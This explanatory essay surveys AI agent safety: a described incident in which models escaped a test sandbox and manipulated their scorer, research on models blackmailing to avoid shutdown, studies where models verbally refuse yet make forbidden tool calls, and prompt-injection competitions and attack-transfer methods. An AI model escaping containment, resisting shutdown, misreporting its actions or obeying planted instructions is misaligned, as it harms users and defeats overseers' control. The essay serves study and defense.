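*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, by the AI Futures Project, which also wrote the scenario "AI 2027", argues that the boldest users set the pace of AI adoption. It cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT in clinical decisions, mostly without waiting for their institutions. This was a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, who had pointed to the slow uptake of complex prediction tools in hospitals and courts as evidence that institutions are careful where the stakes are high.

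Its deeper objection is that controls designed for accidents and ordinary criminals will not hold against a highly capable system that is working against them. Cybersecurity teams can usually assume that their own tools, such as spam filters, are not working against them. But an intelligence agency with excellent computer security still has to worry that some of its officers work for the enemy. The AI Futures Project therefore sees control without alignment as valuable early on, while AI is near human level, and concedes that it might work indefinitely if AI stayed fairly weak.

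Suppose, for illustration, that a model attempts something harmful in 3 out of 100 risky situations, and the limits around it stop 99 out of 100 attempts. If the two kinds of failure are unrelated, harm gets through in 3 out of 10,000 situations. This calculation may work reasonably well for an agent that runs into its limits at random. But an agent trying to get past them will search for the one attempt in 100 that works, and a more capable agent will find it sooner.

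### Two explanations of one break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI models got around the controls that isolated them during a cybersecurity test and broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the models' actions as misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks.

Ajeya Cotra of METR, a group that evaluates AI models, was one of the outside researchers who investigated. In Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, she calls focusing only on securing test environments a "losing battle." Developers can strengthen a sandbox, she says, but in six months the agents will be much more capable, and if they have the same motivations they will look for new holes. She wants a science of training models that are not motivated to cheat, and rules enforced on every company.

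Security firms drew a different lesson. Recorded Future titled its analysis *The Hugging Face Incident Was a Governance Failure*. Katie Moussouris, the founder of Luta Security, wrote that the model was "doing exactly what it was told, in ways nobody anticipated", and called for better monitoring and containment. Both firms sell security services, but IMDA, Singapore's technology regulator, does not, and it also recommended testing and strengthening security controls, sandboxes and credential handling.

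Cotra's evidence suggests that the agents did not simply carry out their instructions. She told Axios that after finding the answers to their test, they went on to study and manipulate the system that would score them. Still, whatever an agent's motive, it can do damage only if it has the opportunity. Better isolation might well have stopped these agents, and Cotra's warning is mainly about their successors.

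### Principles written for the model

If the model itself has to be trustworthy, its developer must decide how it should behave. *Claude's Constitution* describes in detail the values and behaviour that Anthropic intends for its model, Claude. Anthropic uses the document in training and treats it as the final authority over its other guidance for Claude.

A statement of principles is not evidence of how a model behaves, and Anthropic itself warns that Claude may not always live up to its constitution.

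### How far safety training carries over

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on whether training can produce the intended behaviour. Anthropic had earlier found that in fictional dilemmas, AI models from several companies sometimes took seriously harmful actions, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Kutasov and colleagues set out to explain and correct this behaviour in Claude 4.

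Kutasov and colleagues concluded that the main cause of the misbehavior was a gap in Claude's safety training. Nearly all of that training had consisted of ordinary chats without tools, which was enough for a chatbot but did not carry over to an agent. In the test scenarios, Claude seemed to treat the situation as the start of a dramatic story and to act the way its original training text suggests an AI in such a story would. It misbehaved more often when the researchers gave the AI character a name other than Claude. This lends some support to Bengio's worry that models pick up self-preservation by imitating human writing, although Kutasov and colleagues propose more training as the solution.

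They then trained Claude Sonnet 4 on several kinds of data and tested it on honeypots, scenarios that offer a model a chance to misbehave. In these it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. The table shows how often it did so on average, and the amount of training data in tokens (words or pieces of words).

| Added training data | Tokens | Misaligned actions |
|---|---|---|
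| None | None | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the model behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the model also explains its values | About 29 million | About 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | About 85 million | About 1% |
| Chats advising users on the users' own dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

Showing the model good behaviour achieved little on its own but much more when the researchers added the reasons for it. The advice chats were by far the most efficient, even though the model in them had no tools and faced no dilemma of its own. The quality of these chats mattered a great deal. When the researchers skipped the step in which Claude rewrote its answers to fit the constitution, the rate of misaligned actions was 19%.

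In a separate experiment, Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on documents about the constitution and fictional stories about well-behaved AIs, which reduced its blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. Adding tool descriptions to ordinary safety chats also produced a small but significant improvement, even though the chats didn't require the tools. So safety training can carry over from conversation to action, but how much carries over depends heavily on how developers train the model.

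Training a model on situations like those in a pre-release test can improve its score more than its behavior elsewhere. According to the same work, Claude Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate fell almost to zero after Anthropic trained it on dilemmas resembling the honeypots. But in situations far from that training, it still misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5.

Kutasov and colleagues are testing their own employer's models, mostly the small and mid-sized ones. They say their audits cannot rule out situations in which Claude would take catastrophic action on its own. They also lack systematic evidence that the same techniques will keep working as models become more capable. Anthropic has also published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems.

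Supporters of external limits see these admissions as reason enough not to depend on training. Even a 1% failure rate could be too high for an agent that runs at thousands of firms. However, honeypots are deliberately tempting, and ordinary work should contain few situations like them.

Training also raises the question of whether governments should restrict what AI companies release, because testing a model before release is more effective if a bad result can delay the product. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue against such restrictions, saying they burden toolmakers instead of the people who cause harm and can cut the public off from useful tools. They prefer investing in society's resilience to attacks and accidents. This approach makes most sense if the damage from a bad model is limited and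 recoverable, which the AI Futures Project doubts.

### Replies to those who would refuse autonomy

Like Mitchell and colleagues, supporters of external limits want enforced constraints. The two sides differ over ordinary work within those constraints, where security engineers would let the invoice agent pay small bills unattended because the possible loss is capped. But the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners suggest considering alternatives to an agent first, such as dropping a low-value process.

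People who trust training to make agents safe can point to AutoGPT. If an outside programmer can turn a text-only model into an agent in a couple of weeks, then even a developer who never sells agents has a reason to train its models to behave well with tools. When someone else builds an agent from a model, the model keeps its dispositions unless that person can retrain it, but it is no longer constrained by the original developer's sandbox and approval gates.

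People who would withhold autonomy from agents can cite much of the same evidence. Permissions gradually expand, and careful training still leaves some misaligned actions. But their approach requires a person to make every payment, and whether that burden is justified depends on how large the risks are and how well the other safeguards work.

### Where the three positions disagree

The disagreement between refusing autonomy, limiting it and relying on the model comes down to seven questions:

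1. Does a model that refuses a harmful request in conversation also refuse when it has tools? Anyone who relies on the model needs this to be true, or needs training that makes it true.
2. Can developers keep hostile text on the internet from steering an agent? If the design of the harness can do it, the model's judgement matters less. If nothing can, an agent that reads untrusted content should not hold much power.
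3. How much harm do agents do when nobody attacks them, and how much of it comes from honest error? Spending caps and sandboxes work well against mistakes, but less well against an agent that looks for ways around them.
4. What does a malicious user gain from an agent that a text-only model would not provide? Restricting agents does little against misuse if the answer is "not much".
5. Can people supervise what agents do? Mitchell and colleagues want people to keep some control, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect approval of every action to fail but think that monitoring can work.
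6. What changes when many agents act at once? A limit on each agent does not limit their combined effect, and copies of one model share its flaws.
7. Who can trace an agent's actions, and who answers for them? Markets and courts can punish a careless operator only if someone can connect the harm to that operator.

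## Whether a model that refuses in conversation also refuses when it has tools

Developers train chatbots to refuse harmful requests. If that training also applies when a model has tools, developers can test the model in conversation and rely on the result after someone turns it into an agent. Several teams have checked this by giving models the same or very similar requests with and without tools. Almost every model refused less often with tools. The drop varies greatly between models, and some of it probably comes from how the tests work.

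*AgentHarm* (2024), by Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues, gave an early sign that models may refuse less often when they have tools. It contains 110 openly malicious tasks for agents with simulated tools, such as finding a forger online and ordering a fake passport. For 76 of the tasks, the researchers also wrote a chat version, which made a similar request but needed only a written answer. GPT-4o refused 72.7% of the chat versions and 50.0% of the agent tasks. Three Claude models also refused less as agents, by about seven percentage points each. Because the two versions were worded differently, later studies tried to keep the request fixed.

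### Adding tools one step at a time

Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, took AgentHarm's requests and changed only the instructions and tools around them. They tested eight open-weight models, which anyone can download, with between 8 and 70 billion weights. Each model met each request in five conditions:

1. Conversation: the model has no tools, and its instructions ask for an answer in ordinary text.
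2. Agent wording: the instructions encourage tool use, but there are still no tools.
3. Tools visible: the context describes the tools the task needs, but the instructions ask for an answer in prose.
4. Mixed instructions: the tools are visible, and the instructions ask for prose in one place and tool calls in another.
5. Order to act: the tools are visible, and the instructions tell the model to carry out the request.

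The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that each model refused.

| Model | Conversation | Agent wording | Tools visible | Mixed instructions | Order to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 97.1 | 99.0 | 78.7 | 74.4 | 53.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 94.1 | 96.3 | 55.1 | 39.5 | 9.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | 96.8 | 96.9 | 81.1 | 73.0 | 29.5 |
| Ministral-3-8B | 72.5 | 80.6 | 64.2 | 53.5 | 45.4 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 93.5 | 94.0 | 87.1 | 85.0 | 78.0 |
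| Gemma-4-31B | 94.5 | 92.1 | 85.7 | 79.1 | 67.3 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.8 | 98.1 | 88.9 | 82.6 | 79.4 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 89.2 | 97.4 | 71.5 | 64.2 | 60.7 |

All eight models refused less often when told to act with tools than they did in conversation. The refusal rate fell by 15.5 points in Gemma-4-12B and 84.4 points in Llama-3.1-8B. Agent wording in the prompt had little consistent effect. Refusals began to fall when the models could see the tools, even though they were told only to write prose. That step accounted for 23% to 62% of each model's total drop. In six of the eight models, more than half of the drop came only when the instructions also pushed the model to use the tools.

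A model's refusal rate in conversation is a poor predictor of its refusal rate with tools. Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-4-12B both refused about 94% of requests in conversation, but when ordered to act, one refused 9.6% and the other 78.0%.

### The model still registers the harm

A model might refuse less with tools because it does not detect harmful requests in that setting. Rodríguez and colleagues tested this by measuring the models' internal activity just before they began to answer. They averaged the activity for harmful requests, subtracted the average for harmless ones, and used the difference as a scale. A request's position on the scale roughly measures how strongly the model registers it as harmful.

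When models had tools, a scale built only from conversations still ranked a harmful request above a harmless one 76% to 91% of the time, depending on the model. So the models still had information about which requests were harmful, but it led to refusal less readily. In every model, a request had to score higher on the scale with tools than in conversation before refusal became more likely than not.

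The gap was widest among the third of requests that registered as least harmful, where refusal rates in conversation and with tools differed by 43 to 98 percentage points. An accounts assistant that behaved like this might refuse to forge an invoice in either setting, but backdate one when it had the accounting software despite refusing to in conversation. Refusals with tools were also easier to overturn. The same automated attack, with the same budget, overturned 25% of Qwen3-8B's refusals in conversation and 92% of its refusals with tools.

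### Refused in chat, carried out with tools

*Behavior Beyond Text* (Gupta, Saha and colleagues, 2026) compares how a model handles the same request in chat and with tools, because refusal rates alone do not show what happens to a particular request that the model refused in chat. The researchers wrote 2,304 prompts about finance, healthcare, education and law, half of them harmful and half harmless. The prompts come in sets of three that make the same request in plain chat, with tools, and with tools plus more pressing language. A program checks every tool call against 20 forbidden actions, such as retrieving protected health information or leaving a required approval number blank.

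Their main measure is conditioned divergence. Let *R* be the set of harmful requests that a model refuses in chat, and *U* the set on which it makes a forbidden call when it has tools. Then

*conditioned divergence* = (number of requests in both *R* and *U*) ÷ (number of requests in *R*)

Because the measure counts only requests the model refused in chat, a model cannot get a high score simply by refusing very little. The results with ordinary tool prompts, in percentages, were:

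| Model | Refused in chat | Forbidden call with tools | Conditioned divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75.3 | 54.4 | 51.9 |
| Mistral-7B | 43.5 | 35.4 | 28.7 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 76.0 | 28.9 | 22.9 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 63.3 | 17.2 | 13.2 |
| Command R7B | 66.7 | 11.2 | 9.8 |

Each model in the table received 384 harmful requests. Qwen3-14B refused 289 of them (75.3%) in chat, but when it had tools, it made a forbidden call on 150 of those 289 (51.9%).

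The same row also shows how much a chat refusal tells us. Qwen made forbidden calls on 54.4% of all 384 requests, or 209. Since 150 of these were requests it had refused in chat, the other 59 came from the 95 it had not refused, which is a rate of 62%. Knowing that Qwen refused a request in chat therefore lowers the estimated chance of a forbidden call only from 62% to 52%. For Llama-3.1-70B the equivalent figures are 48% and 23%, so its chat refusals are more informative. (Llama's figures are less certain than the others, because its rate of forbidden calls is 29% here but between 45% and 61% in the paper's follow-up experiments.)

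Command R7B did best mainly because it rarely used tools. It called a tool on only 11% of the harmful requests, and all of those calls were forbidden. More urgent wording raised Qwen's divergence to 65.7% but changed the other models' divergence by six points or less.

Sometimes a model refused and took the forbidden action in the same reply. Asked to "quietly pull" a patient's full record without an access request, Gemma-3-27B said it could not, cited privacy law and asked for the patient's number. In the same turn, it called the records tool with a made-up number and requested the protected health information, so someone reading only the text would have thought the model had behaved well.

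Gupta and colleagues also measured the models' internal activity, using a scale much like the one Rodríguez and colleagues built. Readings were lower with tools in four of the five models, and low readings were associated with forbidden calls in all five. But when they restored the readings to their chat level, only 13% to 34% of the forbidden calls disappeared in four of the models. In Gemma, 90% disappeared, but the number of cases was small. A single signal therefore explains only part of the weakening in refusal. Another reason for caution is that Rodríguez and colleagues found that tools shift a model's activity along their scale no more than along scales chosen at random.

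### Leading models

Most of the models in those two studies are fairly small. In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) tested six frontier models in February 2026, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2. They looked for runs in which a model refused in words but still made a forbidden tool call. They did not run a separate chat version of the test.

All six models at least occasionally refused a harmful request in words but still made a forbidden tool call. This happened 219 times, in about 5% of the harmful requests, even when the models were instructed to check that each action was authorised. When the instructions encouraged tool use, GPT-5.2 refused in words 266 times and made a forbidden call in 211 of those runs (79%). Claude did so in 7% of the runs where it refused.

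Under neutral instructions, Claude made no forbidden call in 80% of runs, compared with 21% to 33% for the other five models. But Claude used no tools in 74% of its runs. Among runs with at least one tool call, all six models avoided forbidden calls in only 11% to 24%. Claude's advantage therefore came mostly from not using tools. This does protect people from harmful requests, but it is little evidence of how well Claude chooses once it starts to act.

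*Tool-Framing Bypasses LLM Safety* compares refusals across 1,040 matched pairs of requests, each with a conversational version and a tool version. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 80.7% of the conversational versions and 69.9% of the tool versions. DeepSeek-Chat's refusal rate fell from 76.9% to 46.3%, and gpt-oss-20b's fell from 85.2% to 45.0%. Rodríguez and colleagues measured a drop half as large for gpt-oss-20b, so the size of the drop depends on the test as well as the model.

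Anthropic found the same weakness in its own testing, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.6 wrote mustard gas instructions in an Excel spreadsheet*. When Claude Opus 4.6 operated a graphical user interface (GUI), the company saw some kinds of misuse that were absent or much rarer in text-based interactions. It concluded that "our standard alignment training measures are likely less effective in GUI settings". Claude Opus 4.5 gave similar results.

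Tools can also lead a model to break an ordinary business rule. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (Yu, Carroll and Bentley, 2026) simulated a bank with a limit of $1,000 per transfer and a ban on splitting payments to get around it. In chat, Llama 3.1 70B never gave advice that broke the rules. With a transfer tool, it broke them, or tried to, in 63% of plain requests and 85% of ambiguous ones. In one example, it declined in chat to send $2,000, but as an agent it sent $1,000 twice.

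The exact figures are open to some doubt. The simulation had two versions, one that blocked forbidden transfers and one that allowed them. The model was supposed to receive the same information in both until it acted, and the researchers had turned off random variation in its answers, so its first transfer should have been the same in both. In their example, however, it was $2,000 in one version and $1,000 in the other.

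### When the model reads a web page

Refusals can weaken even when an agent can only look things up. In *Safety Degradation in AI Agents*, Yu, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) tested five small models with no outside information, with Wikipedia and with the open web. On one set of harmful requests, GPT-4o-mini refused 75% with no outside information, 68% with Wikipedia, and 57% or 63% with the web, depending on the agent software. A small Gemma model's refusal rate fell from 88% to 63% with Wikipedia and to about 60% with the web.

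In a closer look at one model, a single retrieved document produced most of the effect, and retrieving more documents or more accurate ones changed little. Instructions to consider ethics and safety partly reversed the effect. On harmless requests, web access made no significant difference to safety. However, the agent software also included instructions to search and summarise, so this study cannot separate the effect of those instructions from that of reading a page.

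Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Relevance as a Vulnerability*, addressed this by keeping the page the same and varying how it reached the model. They paired 320 harmful requests with 1,405 real web pages, in which nobody had planted anything for an AI to find. GPT-4o then rated each answer from 1, a safe refusal, to 5, full compliance. These are the averages for eight open-weight models:

| What the model had | Average harmfulness |
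|---|---|
| No page | 1.80 |
| A relevant page pasted into the prompt | 2.47 |
| A relevant page, fetched after the harmful request arrived | 2.66 |
| A relevant page, fetched before the harmful request arrived | 2.44 |
| An irrelevant page, fetched after the harmful request arrived | 1.72 |

More than three-quarters of the increase appeared when the researchers just pasted the page into the prompt, so a static model has much of the same weakness when its user pastes in an article. Having the model fetch the page added somewhat to the increase, but only when the harmful request came first. Nawal and colleagues suggest that a model is less likely to refuse a request once it has started working on it.

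Pages that warned against the harmful act also raised the score, to 2.25. The harmful details in the answers were often missing from the page, so the model must have supplied them itself. Nawal and colleagues think that a page on a dangerous subject leads the model to use related knowledge from its training, whether the page encourages or discourages harm. The results for irrelevant pages fit this explanation.

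The effect was much smaller in most of the closed commercial models. Warning pages raised the scores of GPT-4, o4-mini and Claude Sonnet by less than 0.1, but those of two Gemini models by 0.39 and 0.61. Filtering the pages would not help much, since a standard safety filter flagged only 39% of the pages that directly supported the harmful act and 19% of those that opposed it.

### How the tests may exaggerate the gap

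These comparisons may overcount refusals in chat. A chatbot with no access to student records will say it can't fetch them, whether or not it objects to the request. One of Gupta and colleagues' chat prompts asks the model to pull a student's academic history and send it to a personal email address. Llama-3.1-70B replied only that it couldn't fulfil the request, and this counted as a refusal. The models almost never declined harmless chat requests, but a request to explain asthma guidelines doesn't need any tools, so this result doesn't show whether models were refusing because they lacked tools. Rodríguez and colleagues may have overcounted refusals too, because they kept AgentHarm's wording in every condition, and a model that can see the right tools has one less reason to refuse.

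AgentHarm's chat versions mostly avoid this problem because the model can complete them just by writing. The gap there was 7 to 23 points, which may be a better guide to how tools affected those older models than the largest drops in later work, although rewriting the tasks for chat adds some uncertainty.

Gupta and colleagues also worded their prompts differently, mentioning specific tools in the tool prompts but not in the chat prompts, so they say they cannot attribute the remaining failures to the tools alone. Some AI services can require a model to make a tool call, which leaves it less room to refuse. Andriushchenko and colleagues report such runs separately, and GPT-4o refused about eight points less often in them. Rodríguez and colleagues' last condition orders the model to act, which also discourages refusal, so the "tools visible" column is the fairer test of the effect of tools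 alone.

In most of Cartagena and Teixeira's scenarios, any call to a tool that reads sensitive data counts as forbidden, so a model that looks up a record and then decides not to reveal it scores the same as one that planned to take it. Some of their 219 cases may be of the first kind. But they also found that, under neutral instructions, personal data reached the final answer in 11% of Claude's runs and 42% to 57% of the other models', which is hard to explain as caution. Rodríguez and colleagues used a program to judge tool calls and another AI model to judge conversations, so some of the gap they found may come from the difference between the judges.

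Finally, the closed models in these studies all date from February 2026 or earlier, and Rodríguez and colleagues switched off step-by-step reasoning where they could. Reasoning might help a model act on what it has already recognized about a request, but it doesn't always. In one of Cartagena and Teixeira's runs, Claude identified a manipulation attempt in its reasoning and decided not to go along with it. It then tried to read four production passwords and keys anyway, on the grounds that the tools had their own access controls.

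None of these problems explains away the cases in which a model refused in words and made the forbidden call in the same run. There is good evidence that a gap exists, but nobody has a reliable estimate of its size for current models.

### Safeguards that follow

Developers should test what a model does with tools as well as what it writes. Some already do. For example, one of Anthropic's system cards (the reports it publishes about its models) includes separate tests for malicious use in coding and in operating a computer. A useful test would use the real product's instructions and tools, because both change the result. In Cartagena and Teixeira's study, safety instructions raised the share of GPT-5.2's runs without a forbidden call from 31% to 73%. The test should also count blocked attempts. In one part of the bank simulation, Llama tried to break the rules in 82% of cases when the system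 blocked violations, but completed a violation in only 41% when it did not.

Adding safety instructions is easy and usually worth doing. The instructions reduced divergence in all five models that Gupta and colleagues tested. It fell from 25% to 3% in Gemma but only from 63% to 39% in Qwen, so instructions are not enough on their own.

Training on tool use addresses the cause more directly. Cartagena and Teixeira suggest that raters should judge an agent's actions, since most safety training has judged only text. Kutasov and colleagues got a small gain from adding tool descriptions to safety chats, which also suggests that such training could help, although they were testing an agent's own misbehaviour, not its response to malicious requests. Adjusting a model's internal signals looks less promising for now. When Gupta and colleagues strengthened the refusal signal enough to stop nearly all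 forbidden tool calls, the models also stopped most of their harmless tool use or produced garbled text.

Operators can also limit which tools appear in the model's context. Rodríguez and colleagues found that a visible tool was enough to lower refusals, so an assistant that only answers questions about invoices should probably not have the payment tool in its context, even with instructions never to use it. They did not test whether removing tools restores refusals in a working product, but the principle of least privilege is a separate reason to leave out tools the assistant doesn't need.

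Checks outside the model should examine the tool call itself, because a model may make a forbidden call while politely refusing in its text. Cartagena and Teixeira's enforcement software blocked forbidden calls and removed personal data from results. Under neutral instructions, it cut the share of runs that leaked personal data by 6 to 31 percentage points, depending on the model. It had no detectable effect on how often models attempted forbidden calls, so an operator who sees many blocked attempts should treat them as evidence of how the model behaves, as well as evidence that the controls work.

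Claude's reasoning about the passwords also shows how one safeguard can weaken another. The enforcement software was running and blocked the calls. Without it, Claude would have read the passwords while assuming something else would stop it. An operator who gives an agent a payment tool should therefore make sure the bank or the harness enforces the limits, since the model may act as though one of them does.

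## Whether hostile text on the internet can be kept from steering an agent

Training a model to refuse harmful requests helps less against prompt injection, where a stranger plants the instruction, because that instruction can look routine. For example, a message announcing a supplier's new bank details may come from the supplier or from a thief.

### Instructions and data in one stream

Prompt injection is possible because the operator's instructions, the clerk's request and the supplier's email all reach the model as one sequence of tokens. Lecture slides from UT Austin describe the user's request and the attacker's text as "the same kind of tokens". Developers mark where each part starts and train the model to give some parts more weight than others. The model usually gives each part the intended weight, but no mechanism guarantees this.

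Early websites had a similar weakness. Many built database commands by pasting in whatever a visitor typed, so a visitor who typed a fragment of a command could get the database to run it. Programmers learned to send the command and the visitor's text separately, so that the database never treats the text as a command. Language models have no separate channel for text that shouldn't be treated as a command. It would also be hard to decide what to put in such a channel, because much of an agent's work is acting on what other people have written. An invoice, for example, is a request for payment. A clerk who has an agent process one wants it to act on the amount, deadline and account number, but to ignore a line at the bottom asking for the customer list.

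Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues gave the first full account of the attack in 2023, in *Not What You've Signed Up For*. Earlier work had looked at users who typed the overriding instruction themselves. Greshake and colleagues showed that an attacker without access to an AI application can inject instructions by leaving text where the application will retrieve it. They demonstrated this on Microsoft's Bing chatbot, among other systems, and warned of data theft and of injections that spread between applications.

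A hidden instruction can only distort a static model's answer, whereas an agent may carry out the instruction. The security company Forcepoint, quoted in Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, calls an AI that can only summarise web pages "low-risk" and one that can send emails, run commands or make payments "a high-impact target". "Low-risk" slightly understates the danger, since a summary that recommends the wrong supplier can also cost money, but someone has to act on that summary, while an agent can act by itself. In EchoLeak, a 2025 case cited in the UT Austin slides, a single email was enough to make Microsoft's Copilot assistant send files to an outsider.

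### A competition to hijack agents

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of a large public competition that the security company Gray Swan AI ran with several AI developers and the British and American government AI institutes. Participants attacked 13 models in 41 scenarios, in which agents called tools, wrote code or operated a computer by mouse and keyboard. In each scenario, the user had given the agent a harmless task, and the participant wrote the text for one email, file or web page that the agent was about to read.

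An attack generally counted as a success only if the agent took the harmful action and its final reply gave the user no sign of it. The 464 participants made 271,588 attempts, of which 8,648 (about 3.2%) succeeded. The attack success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

These rates can overstate or understate the risk. The participants knew more than most real attackers would, because they could read the conversation so far and knew exactly which action they had to trigger. For this reason, Dziemian and colleagues describe the rates as an upper bound on how vulnerable an agent is within a single turn. However, the rates count only attacks that the agent hid from the user, and a real thief may not care whether the user finds out. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts and hid it in roughly half of those. Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 took it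 in 1% to 3% of attempts. The rates also count every draft that a participant tried. Participants submitted only 67,634 attempts for judging, and 12.8% of those succeeded.

More capable models were not reliably safer. Dziemian and colleagues found only a weak, statistically insignificant link between models' scores on a hard science test and their resistance to attack. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored around 85%, but attacks on Gemini succeeded almost twice as often. A model's developer mattered more than its capability, which suggests that training makes a difference. Within the Claude family, the largest model did best.

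### What repeated attempts add up to

A rate of 0.5% sounds low, but an attacker can try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

With *p* = 0.005 and *n* = 200, this gives 1 − 0.995²⁰⁰, or about 63%.

In practice the attempts are not independent, because some situations are much easier to exploit than others. Opus 4.5 failed in only 13 of the 37 scenarios in the main part of the competition. Suppose an attack works 5% of the time in one situation out of ten and never works in the other nine. The average success rate is still 0.5%, but an attacker who makes 200 attempts in a randomly chosen situation has only about a 10% chance of succeeding at least once.

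Developers' own tests show the same pattern. According to *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a summary of Anthropic's published results, a single attack on Claude Mythos Preview succeeded 0.6% of the time on a benchmark called ART, and at least one of 100 attempts succeeded 4.8% of the time. If the attempts had been independent, the second figure would have been 45%. VentureBeat reports that when Claude Opus 4.6 operated a computer without extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time and at least one of 200 attempts succeeded 78.6% of the time, about the rate expected from eight independent attempts.

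The formula can also be too optimistic, because attackers can reuse what works. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the same Claude and GPT models, at least half worked again. One template, with small changes, worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. An attacker could buy the agent product that the invoice firm uses and test emails on it privately. At a success rate of 0.5%, finding one that works would take about 200 attempts on average. The attacker could then send it to every firm that uses the product, and each email might have closer to an even chance of working. For this attacker, the 0.5% rate determines how long the search takes, and it is a poor measure of how safe any particular firm is.

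Attacks also transfer between models, mostly from stronger models to weaker ones. Those that had beaten Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on every other model, but none of the tested attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, Alibaba's open-weight model, worked on Opus 4.5. A firm with a weaker model is therefore exposed to attacks developed against a stronger one.

### Why other tests find higher rates

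Attacks succeeded much more often in two other tests from 2026. In *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) built simulated copies of more than 50 services, including Gmail, PayPal and Slack, and attacked agents that were using them. Attacks by third parties succeeded 55.7% of the time against the weakest agent, which ran on Google's agent software, and about 25% of the time against Claude Code, the most robust agent in the test.

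Much of the difference comes from which attacks the researchers counted. Chen and colleagues used an automated attacker that revised each attack against a stand-in agent until it worked well, then measured how often the finished attacks worked on other agents. The competition's headline rates include all the failed drafts. A fairer comparison is with the competition's rerun of 2,679 successful attacks, which worked 2.5% of the time on Opus 4.5 and 53% on Qwen3 VL, a range that overlaps heavily with DTap's.

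DTap also let the attacker tamper with a tool's description or one of the agent's saved skills, besides planting text in emails and documents. Tampering succeeded more often than planted text, probably because agents treat tools and skills as their own. Some of the strongest attacks combined several pieces that each looked harmless. In one, an email, a chat message and a calendar entry together led an agent to send money to the attacker. Agents were more careful on PayPal and shopping sites than in email and chat. This is only somewhat encouraging for the invoice firm, because its agent reads payment instructions in email.

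In *LivePI*, Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban (2026) carried out a smaller but more realistic test. They ran OpenClaw, a personal agent that connects to a user's chat apps and accounts, on a real machine with live email and chat test accounts, plus a cryptocurrency wallet holding a small balance. They tried 169 attacks with each of five models, and between 10.7% and 29.6% succeeded, depending on the model.

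Group chats account for a disproportionate share of the successful attacks. Fifteen of the 169 attacks were messages in a shared WhatsApp, Telegram or Slack chat, where a stranger addressed the agent directly, and these succeeded with every model. For the most resistant model, 10.7% is 18 successes. If 15 of them came from group chats, only three of the other 154 attacks worked, or about 2%. The equivalent figure for the least resistant model is about 23%. Zhao and colleagues point out that agent software can pass a group message to the model in a role that carries instructions. The model then has little chance of detecting that a stranger wrote it, so the fix would have to be correct labeling by the software rather than a better model.

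### What is already on the web

Researchers wrote all of those attacks for tests. In April 2026 Google reported on a search for real ones in Common Crawl, a public archive that adds copies of two to three billion web pages a month. The team searched for phrases typical of such attacks, had Gemini judge whether each passage looked out of place, and then checked the results by hand. Most of the initial matches were articles about prompt injection.

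Many of the genuine cases were pranks, requests to add context to a summary, or attempts by site owners to turn AI readers away. Others tried to make assistants recommend a business. A small number were crude attempts to steal data or delete the reader's files. Google found few signs of the advanced methods that security researchers had published the year before. The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, though it started from a small base and may still be small. Google expects attacks to grow in scale and sophistication as agents become more valuable targets and attackers automate their work.

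Khodayari, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, examined 1.2 billion web addresses and confirmed about 15,300 injections on 11,700 pages, or roughly one page in 100,000. A few templates accounted for most of the injections. About 70% were in parts of the page that browsers never display, such as comments in the code, so visitors would not see them.

Across 5,200 experiments, 13 AI models complied with instructions embedded in web pages at most 8% of the time. The highest rate was among smaller models that received the page as plain text. Models complied less often when they received the page with its structure intact. Developers often strip pages down to plain text to save money, but this can remove the clue that an instruction came from a hidden comment.

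An agent that browses ordinary websites today is therefore unlikely to meet a competent attack on any given page. The scans are much weaker evidence about an agent with an inbox, because no web crawl can see an email that a thief sends to a single firm. Google's archive also leaves out most social media. Forcepoint did find one web page with a complete PayPal transaction written out for agents able to pay, so someone is evidently preparing for agents like the one in the invoice example.

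### Training the model to resist

Developers have tried hardest to solve the problem in the model itself. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes how the company did this for the agent in its Atlas browser:

1. A second model, trained by reinforcement learning to attack, proposes an injection.
2. A simulator runs the browser agent on it and returns a full record of what the agent thought and did.
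3. The attacker revises the injection and tries again, several times if necessary.
4. OpenAI trains the browser agent on the attacks that worked, and uses them to improve the safeguards around it.

OpenAI's automated attacker can see the agent's reasoning, which gives it an advantage over outsiders. It found attacks that led the agent through dozens of steps, including some methods that OpenAI's human testers had missed. In one demonstration, a user asked for an out-of-office reply, but a planted email led the agent to send the user's resignation to the chief executive instead.

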